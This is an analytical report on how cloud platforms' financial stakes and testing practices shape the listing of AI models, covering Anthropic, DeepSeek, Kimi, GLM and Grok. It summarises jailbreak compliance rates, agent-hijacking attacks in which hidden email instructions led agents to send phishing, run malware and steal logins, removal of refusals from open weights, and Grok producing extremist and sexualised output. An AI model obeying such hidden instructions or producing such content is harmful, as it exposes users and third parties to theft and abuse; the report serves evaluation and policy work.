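The fee gives platforms a reason to list models quickly. A platform earns nothing from a model that isn't in its catalogue, and a customer who builds software around the model on another cloud may not come back. This incentive applies even where a platform owns no part of the developer, so it is relevant to Microsoft's listing of xAI's Grok. Platforms still have a reason to avoid disastrous models, which would drive customers away, but a serious flaw that most customers never encounter would do little to reduce the fee.

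Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A 1% fall in that value would be a paper loss of about $2.4 billion for Amazon.

These gains are large enough to change Amazon's reported profits. In the first quarter of 2026, it recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic, according to Fortune. In the third quarter, AWS's operating income rose 55%, but Amazon's total profit fell slightly, mainly because Amazon did not repeat a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

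A shareholder on this scale has a reason to keep quiet about defects. This pressure may have grown since Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), because investors can now react to bad news within minutes. But a shareholder also loses money if a hidden flaw later causes a scandal. Equity therefore gives a platform a strong reason to report problems privately to the developer, and a much weaker reason to tell anyone else. This is only a tendency, as Amazon's call to the US government about Claude Fable 5 shows that a company with a huge stake may still speak up.

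A platform that trains its own models can gain when a competitor's model looks unsafe, because some customers may switch and regulators may focus on the competitor instead. This incentive can lead the platform to look hard for real faults, which is useful, but it can also lead the platform to exaggerate small ones or test outside models more harshly than its own.

Google probably has the strongest incentive of this kind, because Gemini competes directly with Claude for the same customers. Amazon has less to gain. A Bedrock customer who loses Claude can choose an OpenAI model, and Amazon still earns something from the sale. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that he expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years and that most companies will use several. If he is right, platforms will find it easier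 to do without any one model, which should make them more willing to remove an unsafe one.

Anthropic's infrastructure contracts with the three clouds seem, at first, to make it easier for a platform to remove a model. Anthropic must pay its minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, so if Amazon took one Claude model off Bedrock, Anthropic would still owe Amazon the same amount. Anthropic can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem, except for Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

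Anthropic has to earn the money it owes the cloud platforms, and nearly half its revenue comes through their own marketplaces. A platform that removes Claude therefore reduces the income of a company that owes it tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic had $69.8 billion of commitments falling due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It also had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. It then raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A short suspension on one platform would not put Anthropic's payments at risk, but removing all of Claude for years might.

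If Google withdrew Claude from Vertex AI, the lost sales could also help push Anthropic below the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. Anthropic says it has beaten such targets in the past. But the targets are redacted in the published contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so outsiders can't calculate how much revenue Anthropic could lose before missing them.

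### An example with numbers

Suppose a platform owns 15% of a lab worth $1 trillion, so its stake is worth $150 billion. The platform expects to sell $500 million a month of the lab's new model and keep 20% as a fee. If the model isn't available, some customers will spend a total of $50 million a month on the platform's own model instead. The lab also pays the platform $10 billion a year for computing power.

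In this example, the platform's testers find a universal jailbreak a week before launch, and the lab can fix it in a month. Publishing the flaw would reduce the lab's value by 1%, while a public incident caused by it would reduce that value by 10%. To isolate the financial incentives, the example leaves out running costs, lawsuits and harm to other people.

| Choice | Fees lost | Own-model sales gained | Fall in value of the stake |
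|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for a month and tell only the lab | $100 million | $50 million | None |
| Delay for a month and publish the flaw | $100 million | $50 million | $1.5 billion |
| List on time and tell nobody | None | None | None, or $15 billion if there is an incident |

A private delay costs the platform $50 million overall. Staying silent has a lower expected cost only if the chance of a $15 billion incident is below about one in 300. Few testers who had just found a universal jailbreak could be confident that the chance was that low. The equity stake therefore helps safety in this case by making a private delay worthwhile for the platform.

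Suppose the lab disputes the finding and refuses to delay the release, and the platform must either publish the flaw or list the model and say nothing. Publishing costs the platform $1.55 billion, so it is the better financial choice only if the chance of an incident is above about 10%. At 5%, the platform does better financially by staying silent. This is dangerous because a 5% chance of serious harm is far too high for the public to accept without being told.

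Competition between platforms makes even the private delay less attractive. Suppose a rival cloud lists the model on time and wins customers who would have brought the first platform $1 billion in future fees. The private delay would then cost the first platform $1.05 billion, and silence would have a lower expected cost whenever the chance of an incident is below 7%. If every platform delayed together, none would lose those fees to a rival.

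The lab would still pay its $10 billion computing bill if the platform delayed a model by a month, but permanently removing the model could put that payment at risk. If removal added even a 10% chance that the lab couldn't pay one year's bill, the platform's expected loss would rise by another $1 billion. The platform would then have a reason to prefer repeated small fixes, even for a model that kept failing.

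Perhaps nobody at a real platform does this calculation. The people who run the catalogue focus on sales, the finance department on the stake, and the team building the in-house model on competition from the hosted one. A safety tester could face pressure from whichever group is most insistent. Platforms could partly address this by letting testers delay a listing without approval from anyone responsible for sales or investments.

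### The platforms' reply

The platforms answer that they have long supplied companies they compete with. TechCrunch reported that when AWS's Matt Garman was asked in April 2026 about investing in both Anthropic and OpenAI, he said AWS had years of experience selling alongside partners while competing with them, and that it promised not to give itself an unfair advantage. Netflix, for instance, has run on AWS for years while competing with Amazon's Prime Video.

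This is a reasonable answer to the claim that platforms will sabotage their partners. AWS has far more to lose from a reputation for mistreating customers than it could gain by pushing a few of them towards Nova. Having several investors also gives a lab some protection. Anthropic can sell through Google or Microsoft if Amazon treats it badly, and no cloud company owns enough of it to control it.

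But the reply concerns fairness between businesses, not safety. Netflix would notice if AWS served it badly, and it could leave. If AWS sold a model that helped someone attack a hospital, the hospital might not be an AWS customer, and the customers who could punish AWS might be happy with the model. Years of successful competition with partners are therefore weak evidence of how a platform will act when the people at risk are not party to the deal.

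### What the competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, used its power to demand documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. In January 2025, its staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* that the cloud companies had obtained substantial equity, rights to share revenue and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

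The staff raised three main competition concerns. The partnerships could make it harder for other AI companies to get computing power and skilled engineers. They could make it expensive for a lab to change clouds. They could also give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lacked. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

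The FTC's staff worried that a platform with deep technical access to a lab's model could use it to help its own model team. The platform could also use that access to find dangerous flaws before release. Rules that cut off the access entirely would protect competition but make independent checks harder. A better arrangement would give access to safety testers and withhold it from the people building rival models.

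Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had the narrower task of deciding whether each partnership counted as a merger it could investigate. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify, because Anthropic's British revenue was too low and the two companies' combined share of the relevant markets was too small. That November it cleared Google's partnership with Anthropic, finding that Google had not gained material influence over the lab.

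The CMA took longer to decide on Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained outright control, so there was no new merger to investigate. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, cautioned that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. The finding suggests that Microsoft had some power to affect OpenAI's commercial decisions during the Bing trial in India, though such influence falls well short of responsibility for OpenAI's models.

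Neither authority assessed whether the models were safe, whether the platforms tested them properly or whether an investor would report a dangerous flaw. These questions were outside the scope of their reviews. Customers therefore can't take the decisions as evidence that the financial ties do no harm to safety.

The CMA's reasoning on Amazon also quickly became outdated. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $386 million in 2024, the year of the CMA's decision. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $17.0 billion. Anthropic is probably now large enough for the CMA to review the deal, but the CMA would still have to show that Amazon had gained enough influence for the deal to count as a merger.

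## DeepSeek, Kimi and other Chinese open-weight models on American clouds

The Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, but it began offering its customers this competitor to OpenAI's models later that month. It did so despite OpenAI's claim, noted in BGR's *Microsoft Just Added DeepSeek R1 To Azure AI Foundry And GitHub*, that DeepSeek had built its models using OpenAI's data without permission. Amazon had also listed R1 by 30 January. R1 is open-weight, so neither platform needed DeepSeek's help to run it.

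### Ten days from release to listing

In *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, Foley (2025) reports that Microsoft officials said R1 came with "automated red teaming, content safety integration, and security scanning". In automated red teaming, software sends a model many attack prompts. Ten days is enough for that, but probably not for human experts to study how a model behaves over a long attack. Microsoft made stronger claims in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, saying the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" and extensive security reviews. That description doesn't show how many attacks the model resisted.

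From 30 January, AWS customers could deploy R1 through Bedrock's marketplace on infrastructure they managed themselves, or upload their own copy. In March, AWS began running the model for them. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* said that thousands of customers had already deployed it. The post also praised Bedrock's "robust guardrails", but those are AWS's own product, and their quality doesn't show how R1 behaves without them.

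The two platforms also had different defaults. Microsoft switched its content filters on and let customers opt out. Amazon recommended Guardrails for catching hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) but left customers to set them up. A customer that never changed a setting was therefore better protected on Foundry, at least against the content Microsoft's filters cover.

### What American servers change

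Much of the early alarm about DeepSeek concerned how much data it collected. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", as CyberScoop reported. Prompts entered there go to DeepSeek, but prompts sent to its models on Bedrock or Foundry go to AWS or Microsoft. The weights are only numbers and can't open a connection to China by themselves, so American hosting almost completely resolves this concern.

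Hosting R1 on an American cloud does much less to address two other common complaints, that it answered dangerous requests too readily and that it repeated the Chinese government's positions. Both behaviors come from training, so they persist on any host, and a platform's filters can catch only some of the resulting outputs.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured both problems in September 2025. NIST now calls the centre CAISSI. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, the later R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. Private tests are useful because developers are unlikely to have trained their models on the questions.

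NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI described R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1, which Microsoft and Amazon had listed in January, presumably did no better.

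CAISI also tested the models as agents, which can take actions such as reading email and running programs. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents based on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

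This result partly undercuts the privacy benefit of American hosting. A bank that runs R1 on Bedrock doesn't send its data to DeepSeek. But if it lets R1 read incoming email and use internal systems, a criminal who emails the bank has a better chance of stealing that data than if the bank had chosen an American model.

Readers have some reason to be wary of CAISI's framing. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The numbers are more credible than the political rhetoric, partly because CAISI has since published several results that favour Chinese developers.

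### Later models

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models, and Moonshot makes the Kimi models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with CAISI on the Kimi K3 tests.

| Model and date of report | Ability | Safeguards and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese government talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
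| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind leading US models | No results reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months before it | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of 10 exploit-building tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of 10 attempts | Safeguards did not prevent attempts at offensive cyber work |

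The Kimi K2 Thinking result shows why a platform should test in more than one language. CAISI found that the model's censorship in Chinese was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested by then. An American team checking Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would find little censorship and miss the much higher level that a customer would get when using it to answer questions in Chinese.

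A platform that copies a developer's own scores into its catalogue risks overstating the model's ability, as DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates. According to DeepSeek, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tests, found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

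CAISI also found that Chinese models had become better value. In 2025 one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent on price, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, so a customer's savings depend heavily on the task.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than the earlier DeepSeek models. CAISI tried publicly known attacks on it and none succeeded, although tailored attacks worked sooner on it than on closed American models. A platform therefore shouldn't assume that a weakness in one Chinese model is present in all of them.

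However, GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how the request was framed. It usually refused when a question stated a criminal purpose, even with a jailbreak. It never refused when CAISI asked it to build a working attack from a known software flaw without mentioning a malicious purpose, and a competent criminal would leave out the motive. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also warned that users who run the weights themselves can remove the refusals altogether.

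The Kimi K3 tests measured how useful the model might be to an attacker. One used 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Another test used a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

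These comparisons probably understate Kimi K3's relative value to criminals. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on. An attacker might get more help from a weaker model that answers a request than from a stronger one that blocks it.

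CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not test versions that other companies host, and warned that those could give different results, especially on safeguards. This gap in the evidence is important for platforms because Microsoft's filters might block many of the answers that CAISI received, or very few. Microsoft could settle the question by running the same tests on the Foundry version and publishing the results.

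### What stays in the catalogue

AWS added V3.1 to Bedrock on 18 September 2025, according to AWS News Feed's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). CAISI published its results for that model 12 days later, so AWS customers could not have read them before V3.1 went on sale. AWS may have known about the weaknesses CAISI found from its own tests.

Bedrock also still offers R1. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's technical page, gives its launch date as January 2025, which suggests that Bedrock hosts the original version, not R1-0528. AWS plans to retire the model on 30 March 2027, 18 months after CAISI published its findings. Customers who built software around R1 need time to replace it, but AWS could protect new customers by closing the model to them sooner or by showing CAISI's jailbreak and hijacking results on the page where they choose a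 model.

Customers can run Chinese models on an American cloud even if the platform doesn't list them in its catalogue. Bedrock lets customers upload customised models, including versions of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Google's Model Garden lets them deploy open models from Hugging Face, where CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai weights. Customers can also rent a machine and install the model themselves. A platform that removed every Chinese model from its catalogue would therefore know less about the ones still running in its data centres.

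### Moonshot's safeguard inside the weights

Users can strip out refusals and hosts can leave out filters, so an open-weight developer has a strong reason to limit what the model knows. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing cyberattack material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%.

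*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability amid growing fears about AI-assisted hacking. The change roughly doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. A likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep because it sells the model partly on its coding ability.

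This safeguard is modest, but it works wherever the model runs. Companies that host Kimi K3.1 Pro benefit without installing anything, and the public benefits even when someone runs the model at home. The safeguard is also harder to undo than a refusal, because removing a refusal exposes knowledge the model already has, while missing knowledge has to be taught again with suitable data. A well-funded group could do that, so the change makes misuse harder but can't rule it out. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and cannot take them back.

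In August, Z.ai found its new model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gives defenders a little time to prepare, but once the weights are public, any added controls that depend on refusals face the same problem as GLM-5.2's.

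### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared the trend to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment through American phone networks. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

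The report used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American provider's infrastructure, and its support assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. Airbnb's example supports the chairmen's claim that these models are spreading, but it also weakens the fear that using them means sending customers' data to China.

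The chairmen's strongest evidence of danger concerned GLM-5.3. In September an American AI developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous. But NIST identified GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, and the chairmen said a few thousand dollars of computing would be enough to remove its safeguards.

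The chairmen also accused major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. Amazon and Google own large parts of Anthropic, so they may lose money if a Chinese developer copies Claude and sells the result cheaply. But they can also earn money by hosting the copy. Both companies therefore have a financial reason to remove Chinese models and another to keep them, and neither reason has much to do with whether the models are safe for customers.

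The report made 12 recommendations. As described by Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

- building an American open-weight alternative;
- setting a standard for where models come from;
- creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components inside a product;
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
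- evaluating Chinese models systematically.

Platforms could help most with the bill of materials. The chairmen worried that people can rename an open-weight model, adapt it and pass it on without disclosing its origin. A platform usually knows which model it put in its own catalogue, so it could label the original developer and require companies that resell the model to pass the label on. Models that customers upload would be harder to trace. A rule based only on nationality would also need to define the origin of the Llama versions that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, because their weights originally came from an American company and their reasoning style from a Chinese one.

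The proposed bar on federal and critical infrastructure work makes sense as a precaution, because a hidden flaw would do the most damage there and, according to the report, ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave. The Huawei comparison is weaker for a company that uses an unmodified model through Bedrock, because it can often switch models by changing its software and running new tests. A company like Airbnb, which has customised its models, would have more work. The chairmen estimated that replacement could take months.

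### The case for hosting

The chairmen acknowledged in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) that Chinese models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise, and can reduce dependence on a few American suppliers. That last benefit became clearer in June 2026, when Bedrock customers lost access to Fable 5.

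Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to lower their initial costs. He is probably right about many buyers, because a low price is much easier to see than a hijacking rate, but the claim is too sweeping, since some companies test models carefully.

The low price may not last either. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the chairmen. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence. Users keep the weights they have already downloaded but may have to pay more for the next version.

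### Whether refusing to list a model reduces harm

Platforms' best defence for listing an open-weight model is that people can get the weights elsewhere anyway. This argument is convincing when applied to determined attackers. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026 using an open-source hacking tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model. Someone planning such an attack has little reason to open a Bedrock account, where AWS checks the customer and can suspend the service.

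Someone who downloads a large model still needs hardware that can run it. BigDATAwire's *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS* gives the full R1-Zero model's size as 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill about 670 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people therefore need to rent hardware or find a host. If all three big American platforms refused to list a model, a few careless or poorly equipped criminals might give up, but others would use a smaller cloud or the developer's own service.

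The argument is much weaker for ordinary businesses, which may connect a model to their customers' data without knowing it is easy to hijack. Many will use whatever the catalogue offers and assume Microsoft or Amazon has checked it. If the platform leaves out a badly protected model, some will choose a safer one. Refusing to list a model is therefore likely to prevent more accidents than deliberate attacks.

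Refusing to host a model can also make its use less safe. A company that has already built its product around Qwen may move the model to a rented machine, where the company has to install its own filters and watch for misuse itself. So a platform has a good case for leaving out a model that is easy to hijack and easy to replace, but a weaker one for removing a model that many customers already use.

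Hosting can also restore some of the control that developers lose when they publish weights. According to UK AISI, they can no longer monitor for misuse, improve safeguards as new attacks emerge, control who has access or withdraw the model. A platform can do all of these things for the copy it runs, and it can check that the weights are genuine.

These benefits depend on the platform choosing to provide them. Foundry's default filters, which mainly screen for hateful, sexual or violent content, would probably miss the exploit-building requests that GLM-5.2 never refused. A platform that hosts a strong Chinese model could add a cyber classifier like Fable 5's, turn it on by default and open the unfiltered version only to verified security teams. Attackers could still run the weights elsewhere, but they couldn't use a stolen customer account to build exploits on the platform's machines.

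## Microsoft and xAI's Grok

Microsoft listed DeepSeek's R1 within ten days of its release, but took almost twelve weeks to list Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Microsoft spent part of that time running its own safety tests, on which Grok 4 did poorly. Grok is also the name of the chatbot built on xAI's models, which answers users in public on X, Musk's social network.

### Grok 3 goes on sale

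On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. The company promised to publish its prompts from then on.

Five days later Microsoft put Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 Mini on Foundry. According to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), which retells a report by The Verge, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed to have them ready for the company's Build conference. Although Musk had named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he joined Nadella during the keynote.

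Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) lists xAI's scores in maths, coding and simulated customer service, but no safety results. Content filters were optional, and customers could choose between strict guardrails and "maximum openness for research". Microsoft told customers they could confidently use Grok 3 in "sensitive or regulated environments". It may have had test results to support that, but it published none with the launch.

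xAI had published very little itself. It had released a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and missed its own deadline nine days before the Foundry launch. It had no system card for Grok 3, the report in which a developer normally describes a model's safety tests. A hospital that considered Grok 3 for "medical diagnosis support", one of the uses Microsoft suggested, would have had to do most of the safety testing itself.

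### Grok 4's delay and release

In early July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI deleted the posts (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*). Within days, on 9 July, xAI released Grok 4. It again published no system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

Microsoft was already preparing to sell Grok 4, and the posts caused considerable concern inside the company. Its red team tested the model throughout July, and one source described some of the early reports as "very ugly", according to Çıtak. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one anonymous person and red-teamers are supposed to provoke ugly answers. But in August Microsoft was preparing a private preview for a small number of customers instead of the full launch it had planned. It declined to comment on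 the record.

Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available to Foundry customers on 29 September. In its release post, Microsoft said it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month and put the model through "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks". This time it turned the filters on by default and included them in the price, so customers presumably saved nothing by turning them off. The price was 83% higher than Grok 3's.

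Microsoft's tests found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly through Azure. It published this main finding in the model card, *Grok 4* (2025), the catalogue page where customers read about a model before using it. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft also warned that the model might produce explicit content more readily than others, and that the filters might not cover every kind of harm. It advised customers to use the filters, write safety instructions for the model and run their own tests before putting it into a product.

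Sellers rarely label one of their own products as worse than the rest, as Microsoft did with Grok. Microsoft may have had a motive to be harsh, because it owned a large stake in OpenAI, a rival of xAI. But it also earned money from every sale of Grok, and a false warning would have reduced those sales. The finding is probably sincere, and it gave buyers a comparison that xAI had little reason to make. Microsoft also published benchmark scores, again without saying what score would count as a pass.

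Microsoft was much quicker to host Grok 4 Fast, a smaller and cheaper version of Grok 4. xAI released it on 19 September, and it was on Azure by the 24th (Microsoft, 2025), five days before Grok 4. It is hard to see why Microsoft was cautious for months with Grok 4 but took less than a week with Grok 4 Fast, unless the smaller model was safer or Microsoft had tested it before its public release.

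### What moving from X to Azure changes

xAI writes the system prompt for Grok on X, where the chatbot also reads other people's posts before it replies. On Azure, the customer writes the prompt and decides what else the model can read. A repeat of the "white genocide" episode is therefore unlikely there, because a careless or malicious change to the prompt on X wouldn't affect a bank's assistant on Foundry.

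xAI gave a similar explanation for the Hitler posts. It said that an update to the code around the chatbot had made it echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, and that the underlying model was not the cause. If so, the Azure version would not have had the same fault. But a prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model is capable of, and some models resist bad instructions better than others. Microsoft was testing Grok for use outside X, and it still came out worse than the other models. Some of the problem was therefore probably in the weights.

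Moving a model to another platform can also remove a safeguard. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* describes xAI's safety methods, which include training the model to refuse harmful requests and adding instructions on honesty and political objectivity to the system prompt. On Azure, those instructions protect customers only if someone adds them to the system prompt again.

Azure's filters would probably have blocked open praise of Hitler. They are much less likely to block a polite answer with a political slant or a confident falsehood about South Africa, since neither needs to contain hateful language. They also aren't designed to detect an agent doing its job dishonestly.

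The contract also differs, because Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services applies in addition to xAI's own policy. These terms let Microsoft act against a customer who uses Grok to harass people, but they don't help a customer who follows the rules but whose chatbot suddenly insults its users.

### The image scandal and the 2026 listings

Around the start of 2026, X users got Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature in January.

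No cloud platform is publicly known to have removed or suspended a Grok model in response. On 27 February, Moneypenny (2026) announced in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* that Microsoft had made Grok 4 "generally available", a label it had withheld since September, and had added Grok 4.1 Fast to Foundry.

Microsoft had reasonable grounds to treat the scandal as separate, because the Grok 4 it sold could read images but produced only text, so it could not have made the pictures. The scandal was still relevant to whether xAI could be trusted to test its products before release. xAI had a warning the previous August, when Grok made unauthorised images of Taylor Swift while Microsoft was preparing a private preview. A platform that relies on a developer's safety work should consider the developer's safety record, including on products the platform does not sell.

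Microsoft became stricter about how customers used Grok. With Grok 4.1 Fast, it added its own safety prompt, which customers cannot disable. It didn't link this change to the images, but it warned that the model had an increased risk of producing explicit content. It also turned its advice about filters and safety messages into a requirement in the model cards for *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* and later models.

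| Model | On Foundry from | Microsoft's published safety finding | Filters and safety messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 19 May 2025 | None in the launch post | Filters optional |
| Grok 4 | 29 September 2025 | "Less aligned" than other models | Filters on by default; both recommended |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 February 2026 | "Less safe", with significantly higher jailbreak success | Both required, plus Microsoft's fixed prompt |
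| Grok 4.20 | 8 April 2026 | "Less safe", with significantly higher jailbreak success | Both required |
| Grok 4.3 | By September 2026 | "Less safe", with significantly higher jailbreak success | Both required |
| Grok 4.6 | 26 August 2026 | No comparison on the card in late August | Card rules out attempts to bypass built-in safety mechanisms |

Microsoft conceded in its model cards, *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3*, that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks", which include hate, sexual content, violence and the glorification of self-harm. Yet it sold both models under the label "Direct from Azure", which it describes as a "select portfolio" that it manages itself. A customer who sees only the label could easily get the opposite impression from one who reads the cards.

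xAI's own disclosures had improved by then. It published a card for Grok 4 before Microsoft opened the model to all customers, and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, the day before Microsoft listed that model in public preview. xAI tested whether Grok 4.20 would carry out openly malicious tasks as an agent, such as fraud or harassment. It also tested whether hidden instructions could hijack the model, and gave an early version to outside evaluators.

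Microsoft's and xAI's tests may not measure the same weaknesses. xAI's jailbreak test used single-message templates and counted cases where a template made Grok answer a request it would otherwise have refused. An attacker who works over many messages could do better. The test also did not count requests that Grok answers without a jailbreak, although xAI measured refusals separately. The outside evaluators concentrated on catastrophic risks, while Microsoft's warnings were mostly about hate, sex, violence and self-harm. Grok could therefore do well in xAI's tests and still be a poor choice for a public chatbot.

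### Amazon starts selling Grok

When Microsoft opened Grok 4 to its customers in September 2025, Oracle was the only other cloud selling it, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon began selling Grok on 15 June 2026. AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) recommended Grok 4.3 for customer support, web development, case law research and questions about financial documents.

Microsoft found Grok 4.3 less safe and easier to jailbreak than other models it offers. A company that wants to use Grok 4.3 for customer support on Bedrock would benefit from reading Microsoft's model card first. It shouldn't assume that Bedrock provides the same protections as Microsoft. For example, the prompt that Microsoft adds to Grok 4.1 Fast is specific to Microsoft's deployment.

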